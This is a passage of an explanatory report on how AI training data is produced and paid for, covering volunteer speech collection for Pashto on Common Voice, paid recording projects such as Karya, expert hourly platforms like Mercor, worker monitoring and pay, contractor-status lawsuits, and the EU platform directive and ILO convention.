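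### Volunteers on Common Voice

Common Voice doesn't pay its speakers. Volunteers read sentences aloud, and others vote on the clips. Two votes in favour approve a clip, and two against reject it (Rahman and Rehman, 2026, *Pashto Common Voice*).

Mozilla Common Voice's *Release live* (2025) reports that version 24.0, from December 2025, contained 38,932 hours of recordings in 289 languages, and that volunteers had validated 25,886 hours (66%). The notice for version 26.0 reports another 598 hours, with about 25% of scripted recordings still waiting for validation. It gives no new total, but version 25.0 had also added about 2,545 hours of Pashto, a language of Afghanistan and Pakistan, so the total is probably above 42,000 hours.

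Free recordings still take a lot of organising. Before anyone could record in Pashto, Rahman and Rehman's team translated over 1,200 pieces of text on the website. They also extracted about 27,000 sentences from Wikipedia, of which only about 5,000 passed review. The project still had just nine speakers in March 2024. Three months later it had 971, after a co-organiser arranged coverage by the Pashto service of the US broadcaster Voice of America. Growth then slowed, and 20 new speakers joined in the third quarter of 2025. *Building Collaborative Speech Corpora for Low-Resource Languages* (Vladu, Fernández Rei and Pérez Lago, 2026) describes a similar reliance on events, students, companies and validation marathons in Galicia.

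### What the Pashto recordings contain

Jahani, Dawodi and Baktash (2026) report in *From Scarcity to Scale* that Common Voice's Pashto collection grew from 1.49 hours in June 2023 to 2,768.7 in December 2025. Rahman and Rehman counted 147 hours in September 2025, so the collection grew 19-fold in the last quarter, while the number of speakers grew only about 4.5-fold. Pashto accounted for 87% of the hours added to Common Voice that quarter.

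Volunteers had validated only 975.89 of the 2,768.7 hours. They had rejected about 6% of the clips on which voting had finished, so most of the unusable audio was still awaiting votes. The validated share has since risen. Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026) lists 5,313.64 hours of Pashto in March 2026, of which volunteers had validated 3,041.86, or 57%.

The narrow range of heavy contributors is a more lasting problem. Jahani and colleagues measured how unevenly the 6,654 speakers had contributed with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone contributes equally and close to 1 if one person does everything. It was 0.941. A collection in which 6% of speakers had recorded equal amounts and everyone else nothing would score about the same. The March 2026 figures point the same way. Speakers who had stated a gender recorded 63% of the clips, yet they made up fewer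 than 4% of all speakers. (The exact share is uncertain because the counts on the page don't agree with one another.)

The English collection in the same Mozilla Common Voice release was similar in size, at 3,766 hours, but came from 99,724 speakers. They recorded an average of just over two minutes each, compared with 39 minutes for Pashto speakers.

Sentences repeat too, though Jahani and colleagues consider this a smaller problem. The validated clips covered 59,369 different sentences, averaging about 12 recordings each. About 36% of the sentences accounted for half of the clips. Recordings of one sentence in 12 voices help a model learn how speakers vary but add no new words. If the same few voices read most of the sentences, the model learns less from the repetition.

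It is also hard to check who the data represents. Speakers in their twenties and thirties recorded 79% of the clips in December 2025, and those known to be 60 or older recorded under 0.1%. Speakers who said they were women recorded 58%, and those who said they were men recorded 0.3%, but 42% of clips had no gender attached. Jahani and colleagues listened to 300 of the clips with no gender attached, and many sounded male.

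The recordings can still be useful. Rahman and Rehman trained a small version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, on the December 2024 release, and it got 13.4% of words wrong on other Common Voice recordings. Without training on Pashto, the same model got 99% wrong on a different test. The result applies to short sentences read aloud, which are easier to recognise than conversation.

### Paying people to speak

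A requester who pays can choose whom to recruit. Abraham and colleagues recruited 12 people in a tribal village, 12 in an urban slum and 12 engineering students. Nobody in the first two groups owned a smartphone, and the village had no mobile signal. The researchers lent them phones that cost less than $50, with earphones and an app that worked offline, and came back two weeks later to collect the recordings.

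They found the recordings from the low-income groups comparable in quality to the students'. This is good evidence that the approach can work, but with only 12 people in each group, it doesn't show that quality would hold up across thousands of strangers. Each participant earned Rs 3,000 (about $45), slightly more than the local minimum wage for two weeks of full-time work. If each sentence took ten seconds to read and play back, the job took a little over eight hours and paid about $5.40 an hour. A phone could cost as much as its user earned, so the price per hour of speech stays low only if the phones are lent out again.

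The study extended a research project called Karya. One of the study's authors, Manu Chopra, later co-founded an organisation of the same name, which sells data to technology companies and pays low-income Indians to produce it. Marketplace's *How one company hopes to alleviate poverty in India with “ethical data”* reports that workers receive text prompts on their phones, record themselves and send the audio back for a quality check. DRK Foundation, which funds Karya, says workers receive their money through mobile banking after the check.

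NDTV reported in 2026 that Karya pays about $5 (Rs 455) an hour for reading sentences aloud. DRK Foundation puts this at nearly 20 times the Indian minimum wage. It is unclear whether the hour includes time spent waiting for tasks or making recordings that fail the check.

By July 2026 Karya had paid $4.42 million in wages in India and had more than 200,000 workers. That averages at most $22 each, or less than four and a half hours' pay at $5 an hour. Some workers may never have done a task, and others have probably earned much more. But the average worker has so far received a small extra payment from Karya rather than a regular income, because even a high hourly rate adds little to people's incomes without enough work.

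The quality of Karya's recordings is also unclear. *Leveraging AI for Linguistic Inclusivity*, from the Indian government's policy think tank NITI Aayog, credits Karya with a service level of over 95% on more than 40 million tasks. A service level normally measures whether a supplier delivered what its contract promised, so this doesn't mean that 95% of recordings were accurate.

The Kenyan project used payment to get a better mix of speakers. Wanzare and colleagues set quotas of half men and half women, with at least 15% of speakers from each of five age groups. Local organisers, often respected community figures, recruited people to fill the quotas. The project still had too few people over 50 and, in some areas, too few women. Older phones couldn't run the app reliably, which probably excluded some of the people the project needed.

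| Collection | Pay to speakers | Speakers | Average per speaker | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice, Pashto, March 2026 | None | 8,239 | 39 minutes | From 2 hours in its first nine months of releases to over 2,500 in a quarter |
| Abraham and colleagues, Marathi | About $15 per recorded hour | 36 | 3 hours | 109 hours from three two-week studies |
| Wanzare and colleagues, five Kenyan languages | Unknown | 4,777 | 38 minutes | Unknown |
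| Karya, all types of task | About $5 per hour worked | Over 200,000 workers | Unknown | Unknown |

The full cost of a usable hour is unknown for all four, because the pay figures leave out staff, text, software and checking. The Pashto and Kenyan averages are almost identical, but they don't show how unevenly people contributed. A requester who pays can cap the number of clips per person, which is probably the cheapest way to avoid the concentration seen in the Pashto data. Volunteers are good value when a campaign attracts enough people, but a developer with a deadline can't count on that.

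### Consent and royalties

Paying speakers can make it harder to protect their identity. Many people in the Kenyan project were uncomfortable giving their ID and phone numbers, and some doubted that the payments would come. Common Voice lets volunteers contribute without stating their age or gender, and its terms forbid downloaders from trying to identify them. But the recordings are in the public domain and anyone who accepts the terms can download them, so volunteers who change their minds can't recall copies that others already hold.

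IISc has offered Rs 900 per 60 minutes of usable audio to people who record conversations with friends or relatives in a local dialect. The person who takes the job has agreed to the recording and earns the money, but the data also includes the other speaker's voice. The same is true when people are paid to record their phone calls. Buyers should get consent from both speakers, and checking the audio for noise or misreading won't show whether both consented.

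Most speakers earn nothing when a buyer reuses their recordings, but Karya is an exception. According to TIME, its workers receive the proceeds whenever it resells the data they made, on top of their original wages. Karya itself makes a broader promise of royalties whenever the data is used. It is unclear how much workers have received this way. Royalties also depend on demand, so a speaker of a language that few companies want may never get any.

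Mozilla Data Collective, a dataset marketplace that grew out of Common Voice, plans to let communities charge for their data. Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Data Collective redefines how AI data Is created* (2025) announced that owners would set the price and keep all of it, while buyers would pay the platform an extra 5%. In May 2026 Mozilla Foundation still described payments as coming soon. It was also introducing a way for owners to approve each buyer before a download, which gives them more control than a public-domain release.

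The money would go to whoever uploaded the dataset, who may not be the speakers. Suppose an organisation records 500 people and sells a licence for $1,000. The buyer pays $1,050 and the organisation gets $1,000, or $2 per speaker if it shares the money equally. If it pays by the minute instead, and contributions are as uneven as in the Pashto collection, a few dozen people would get nearly all of it. Before agreeing to record, speakers therefore need to know how the organisation will divide the money.

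## How do platforms that pay by the hour choose people and set rates?

Most of the work described so far takes seconds or minutes and pays cents. AI developers now also buy work that takes a professional several hours, and the platforms that supply it mostly pay by the hour. Mercor, one of the best known, started in 2023 by matching software engineers abroad with technology companies. It turned to training data after AI developers kept asking it to find professionals who could produce such data.

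Much of what is publicly known about daily life on these platforms comes from Josh Dzieza's March 2026 investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine. He interviewed more than 30 workers, most of whom asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation. 凤凰网 also published the article in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026).

### Why buy hours instead of tasks?

Dzieza says demand for professionals grew because AI developers worried that progress would stall. Chatbots trained on people's ratings had become good at sounding clever but were too unreliable for much real work. Programming was an exception, because a computer can check whether code runs, so a model can learn by trial and error. A computer can't check a financial analysis or an advertisement in the same way.

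Developers pay professionals to write rubrics, which are detailed lists of criteria that a good answer has to meet. Workers also write a "golden output" (the ideal answer) and sometimes a "reasoning trace" that explains each step towards it. They also look for "stumpers", which are requests that the model fails. In some projects, teams act out a workplace. One team produced emails, meeting notes and forecasts for an imaginary mining company that was considering whether to build data centres, and a second team used those documents to set tasks that the model would fail.

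Jobs like these vary too much in length for a single posted price to work well. Suppose a requester offers $360 for a rubric that it expects to take four hours. An expert who finishes in three hours earns $120 an hour, but one who needs eight earns $45. An expert can't tell in advance how long the rubric will take, especially if she also has to stump the model, so she may refuse the job or write the shortest rubric that will pass. A rate of $90 an hour would pay her for the time she spends on difficult cases. The requester also has few known answers on which to base an accuracy bonus, since it is paying her to define a good answer.

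Some contracts still pay piece rates. Mercor's *Contracts* describes "deliverable-based" contracts, typically for projects involving rubrics, which pay a fixed sum once the worker has submitted every assigned piece and all of them are approved. As with Mason and Watts's quota, workers earn nothing for an unfinished set. The contract can also end without notice if the customer changes its plans.

### From AI interview to cancelled project

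One of the people Dzieza interviewed, whom he calls Katya, had lost her work in content marketing to AI. She followed a LinkedIn advert for copywriting at $45 an hour or more to Mercor's site, where an AI interviewer named Melvin asked her to turn on her camera. She suspected a scam and closed the page. A few weeks later, when she was still unemployed, Mercor invited her to apply and she did the interview, in which Melvin asked specific questions about her CV.

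Mercor's candidates take a 20-minute video interview with an AI, which they can retake up to three times, according to Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm. Some roles also require a written exercise. Mercor reuses the results, so a doctor who has passed an assessment of diagnostic reasoning doesn't have to repeat it for each new project. When someone's results, skills and availability fit a job, Mercor shows their profile to the hiring team, which can make an offer based on it. This matches people to work more carefully than first come, first served, but it is unclear how well a short conversation with an AI predicts the quality of someone's rubrics.

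Katya's offer arrived several weeks after the interview. She had to sign a contract, agree to a background check and install monitoring software. She then joined a Slack channel (a workplace chat room) where several hundred people were writing example questions for a chatbot, along with ideal answers and rubrics. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results. Managers referred to the customer only as "the client". She enjoyed the work and thought the pay was good.

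Two days after Katya started, the project paused. A few days later, a supervisor told everyone it was cancelled. She had been counting on the money for a deposit on a flat.

Katya's next offer came on a Sunday evening, and the onboarding call began 45 minutes after she signed. She rated conversations between a chatbot and its users. Managers announced tasks half an hour ahead, and everyone rushed to do as many as possible before they ran out. A third project closely resembled the first, but it paid $8 an hour less and she also had to stump the model in the same amount of time.

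Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed said that demands rose while time limits got shorter and pay fell. A passage from his article quoted by Almost Social (2026) describes workers rejoicing when tasks arrived at 7 p.m. One asked how long the work would last, and another also wanted to know, to see whether there would be time to sleep.

Large projects can end just as suddenly. Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers* reported that Mercor ended a project for Meta, then offered some of the workers similar work for less. According to Futurism's *Short Changed*, the first project, Musen, employed about 5,000 people at its peak and paid $21 an hour, while the new one, Nova, started at $16. In the offer email, Mercor justified the lower rate by promising steadier work and a higher limit on weekly hours. Someone who had worked 30 hours a week on Musen would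 need more than 39 hours on Nova to earn the same.

### What do the jobs pay?

AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* collects hourly rates from the platforms' public job boards. On 4 December 2026, it covered 3,988 open roles with a stated rate. Among roles open to US residents, the median rate was $90 an hour for mathematics and science, and the same for red-teaming (trying to make a model behave badly). For the typical kind of work, the highest-paying platform advertised 4.35 times as much as the lowest-paying one.

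| Kind of work | Lowest platform median | Highest platform median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law, medicine and finance (US residents) | $24, Volga Partners | $300, Surge AI | 12.5 |
| Red-teaming (US residents) | $50, Mercor | $150, AfterQuery | 3.0 |
| Finance and accounting | $18, Volga Partners | $180, Surge AI | 10.0 |
| Law | $20, RWS TrainAI Community | $141, IXO | 7.1 |
| Medicine and nursing | $37, Invisible | $180, Handshake AI | 4.9 |
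| Software and IT | $30, Rise Data Labs | $110, IXO | 3.7 |

Differences in the work probably explain part of the gap, since "medicine and nursing" can cover both a surgeon and a newly qualified nurse. The last four rows may also mix jobs in richer and poorer countries. But a gap of more than four to one among jobs open to US residents is hard to explain by skill alone. Each platform has its own application process, and workers often don't know who the customer is, so they can't easily compare jobs or move to a better one. Similar obstacles gave requesters on Mechanical Turk considerable power over pay.

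These are advertised rates from a job board that has an interest in making the work look attractive. An advert for $300 an hour doesn't show how many people will get that rate, or for how many hours. The same applies to the most striking figures in the press. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, lists offers of $400 an hour for attorneys, $170 for condensed-matter physicists, and up to $120 for software engineers.

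Actual payments suggest that most people earn much less. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times story. That averages about $133 each per day, or an hour and a half of paid work at $90 an hour, so the average contractor must either work short hours or earn well below the typical advertised rate for expert work.

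### What American data workers reported

In 2025 the campaign group TechEquity and a branch of the Communications Workers of America, a trade union, surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 in depth. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a median wage of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $22,620 over a full year.

Unpaid waiting lowers the real hourly rate. Two-thirds of the respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they received pay when no tasks were available. Someone who earns $15 an hour for 29 hours and waits another eight without pay averages $11.76 an hour.

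More than half of the surveyed workers who had a time estimate for each task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. About 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. If that is typical, a requester may be paying workers for time they spend guessing what it wants.

The sample is small, and a union that campaigns for these workers may hear more from unhappy ones. Many respondents worked for contractors that supply large technology companies, so their wages aren't directly comparable with rates for lawyers and physicists. The executive summary includes no replies from the companies. The findings are better evidence that unpaid waiting is common than of how many workers it affects.

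### Who pays for slow work?

Under hourly pay, a requester pays twice as much for a rubric that takes twice as long, so it has a reason to monitor how people use their time. It could ignore this when it paid 5 cents a label.

Mercor requires hourly workers to use Insightful, a program that times their work and may take periodic screenshots. Mercor's *Time tracking pay* promises pay for all legitimate recorded time, even if the work is poor. Workers usually earn nothing for time they forget to record. Only a human reviewer can decide to withhold pay, for example because the timer ran while nobody was working. Workers have until the end of the next pay week to dispute a deduction with their project lead, and the decision is final. Anyone who loses hours this way should not expect to stay on the project.

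Insightful, the monitoring company, presents its software as protection against fraudulent contractors. Fraud is a real risk for buyers of human expertise, because a worker could leave the timer running or have a chatbot write the rubric.

Mercor also limits weekly hours to prevent burnout and ensure people get regular feedback. This caps how much a slow worker can cost. *Hour limits* gives a default maximum of 40 hours shared across all contracts, although *Contracts* gives a maximum of 80 hours across several hourly projects.

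The limit on each task matters more. In the earlier example, suppose Mercor allows four hours for a rubric at $90 an hour, and a worker needs six. If she stops the timer after four hours and finishes the job unpaid, she earns $360 for six hours, or $60 an hour, the same as under a piece rate of $360. But if she finishes in three hours, she gets only $270. A strictly enforced limit therefore lowers her hourly pay when she is slow, as a piece rate does, but doesn't raise it when she is fast.

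This seems to happen. Chris, a television writer whom Dzieza interviewed, noticed that people who admitted to going over the time limit disappeared from the project. He began turning Insightful off while he read instructions and working unpaid when he ran over. This breaks Mercor's rule that workers keep the timer running during project tasks. Hiding the extra time also makes the limit look realistic to managers, who then have less reason to extend it and may shorten it.

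Another worker, a retail expert, had her time limit for each task cut from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. At an unchanged hourly rate, that cuts the payment per task by 56%. The shorter limit was meant to save money, but it led her to turn off the monitoring software and break the rule against using AI by asking chatbots to help her write questions that chatbots couldn't answer. As a result, the customer got less of the human expertise it was paying for.

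The threat of removal can be a strong incentive to do good work. A worker with 80 hours left on a project that pays $90 an hour would lose $7,200 if she were removed, whereas a worker whose label was rejected on Mechanical Turk lost a few cents and got a slightly lower rating. But if the project is likely to end tomorrow, she has much less to lose. Frequent cancellations therefore weaken one of the few incentives that hourly pay provides, except among people who are desperate for the next offer.

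Workers also go unpaid before and between projects. Mercor tells them to finish the paperwork and set up Insightful before they start to log time, though it pays for required training once the contract is running. They lose far more income in the gaps between projects. Chris waited months for new work, and another writer was told for five weeks that her project was about to restart. Someone who works 30 hours a week at $90 an hour, but for only 20 weeks of the year, makes $54,000. A job with the same weekly hours for 50 weeks would pay that much at $36 an hour.

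### Lawsuits over contractor status

Like microtask workers, most hourly workers on these platforms are contractors without employees' rights. Plaintiffs in several lawsuits argue that the platforms control these workers so closely that they are really employees.

*McKinney v. Scale AI*, filed in San Francisco in December 2024, is the case that has gone furthest. Steve McKinney had worked for Outlier, Scale AI's platform for tasks such as writing and rating chatbot answers. According to New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025), the complaint alleged that the company promised $25 to $40 an hour and then used algorithms to reduce it. King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, from a law firm that represents workers, adds that Scale allegedly took screenshots and docked pay when tasks ran over its time estimates.

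California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business and has an independent trade in that kind of work. Scale would probably have struggled to prove the second condition, because its business is producing labelled data. A marketplace that only connects workers with requesters might find it easier to argue that labelling is outside its usual business.

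Scale denied liability but agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle. The settlement covers people who worked for Scale, a related company called Smart Ecosystem, or the staffing firm HireArt while living in California between 10 December 2020 and 28 February 2026. The court has given preliminary approval, but it is unclear whether final approval has followed. Because the parties settled, no court ruled on whether the workers were employees, and other platforms can still contest whether theirs are.

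Mercor faces a similar claim. *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says* (Koo, 2026) describes *White v. Mercor*, a proposed class action filed in a federal court in Texas on 8 May 2026. The suit alleges that Mercor misclassified more than 30,000 workers to avoid payroll taxes and benefits. In June, Mercor asked the judge to send the dispute to arbitration (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). There is no public sign of a ruling yet. Arbitration would move the case out of open court and could leave workers to bring their claims one at a time.

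Other suits concern how Mercor handles the information it collects. At least four contractors sued in April 2026 over an alleged data breach in March, according to HR Dive. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors data handling* lists further allegations, including that the company gave clients data from monitored computers and used recorded interviews to train AI models. Mercor strongly disputes the claims.

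### Can the law limit pay set by an algorithm?

The European Union adopted its Platform Work Directive in 2024 and gave governments until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) explain in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that the directive presumes people are employees if a platform controls their work, unless the company proves otherwise. Time limits, screenshots and caps on hours look like this kind of control, but national authorities and courts will have to decide whether they count.

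Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to an EUobserver count cited in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Simet and Bacciarelli report that Germany and Denmark were among eight countries that had not published a draft. The EU's Court of Justice can fine countries that are late. Trade unions warn that some governments plan to weaken their existing labour laws, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026).

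According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026), the EU directive gives workers the right to get information about automated systems, to have a person review significant decisions, and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions. It doesn't set pay rates or stop platforms from using software to set them. If an algorithm docked a worker's pay because she exceeded a time estimate, she could ask how the system worked and probably have a person review the decision, but the reviewer could still conclude that the estimate was fair.

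Employee status would help the lowest-paid workers more, because it brings a minimum wage. For a lawyer who earns $90 an hour, sick pay and protection from sudden dismissal would matter more than the minimum wage.

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, adopted a global treaty on platform work on 12 June 2026. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to The Online Citizen's *ILO adopts landmark convention on decent work in the platform economy* (2026). The ILO's *Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026* (2026) covers work done online as well as at a specific location, and Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* lists data work among the jobs the treaty addresses. The treaty applies to the self-employed as well as to employees, according to Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No 193* (2026),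 so a data worker wouldn't have to win a dispute over her employment status to be covered.

The ILO's gig work treaty requires platforms to disclose how automated systems affect work and earnings, according to Particle News' *ILO Adopts First Binding Global Standards for Gig Workers*. But it binds only countries that ratify it and write it into their own laws, and the ILO can't enforce it directly. In December 2026 Simet and Bacciarelli were still urging governments to ratify it.
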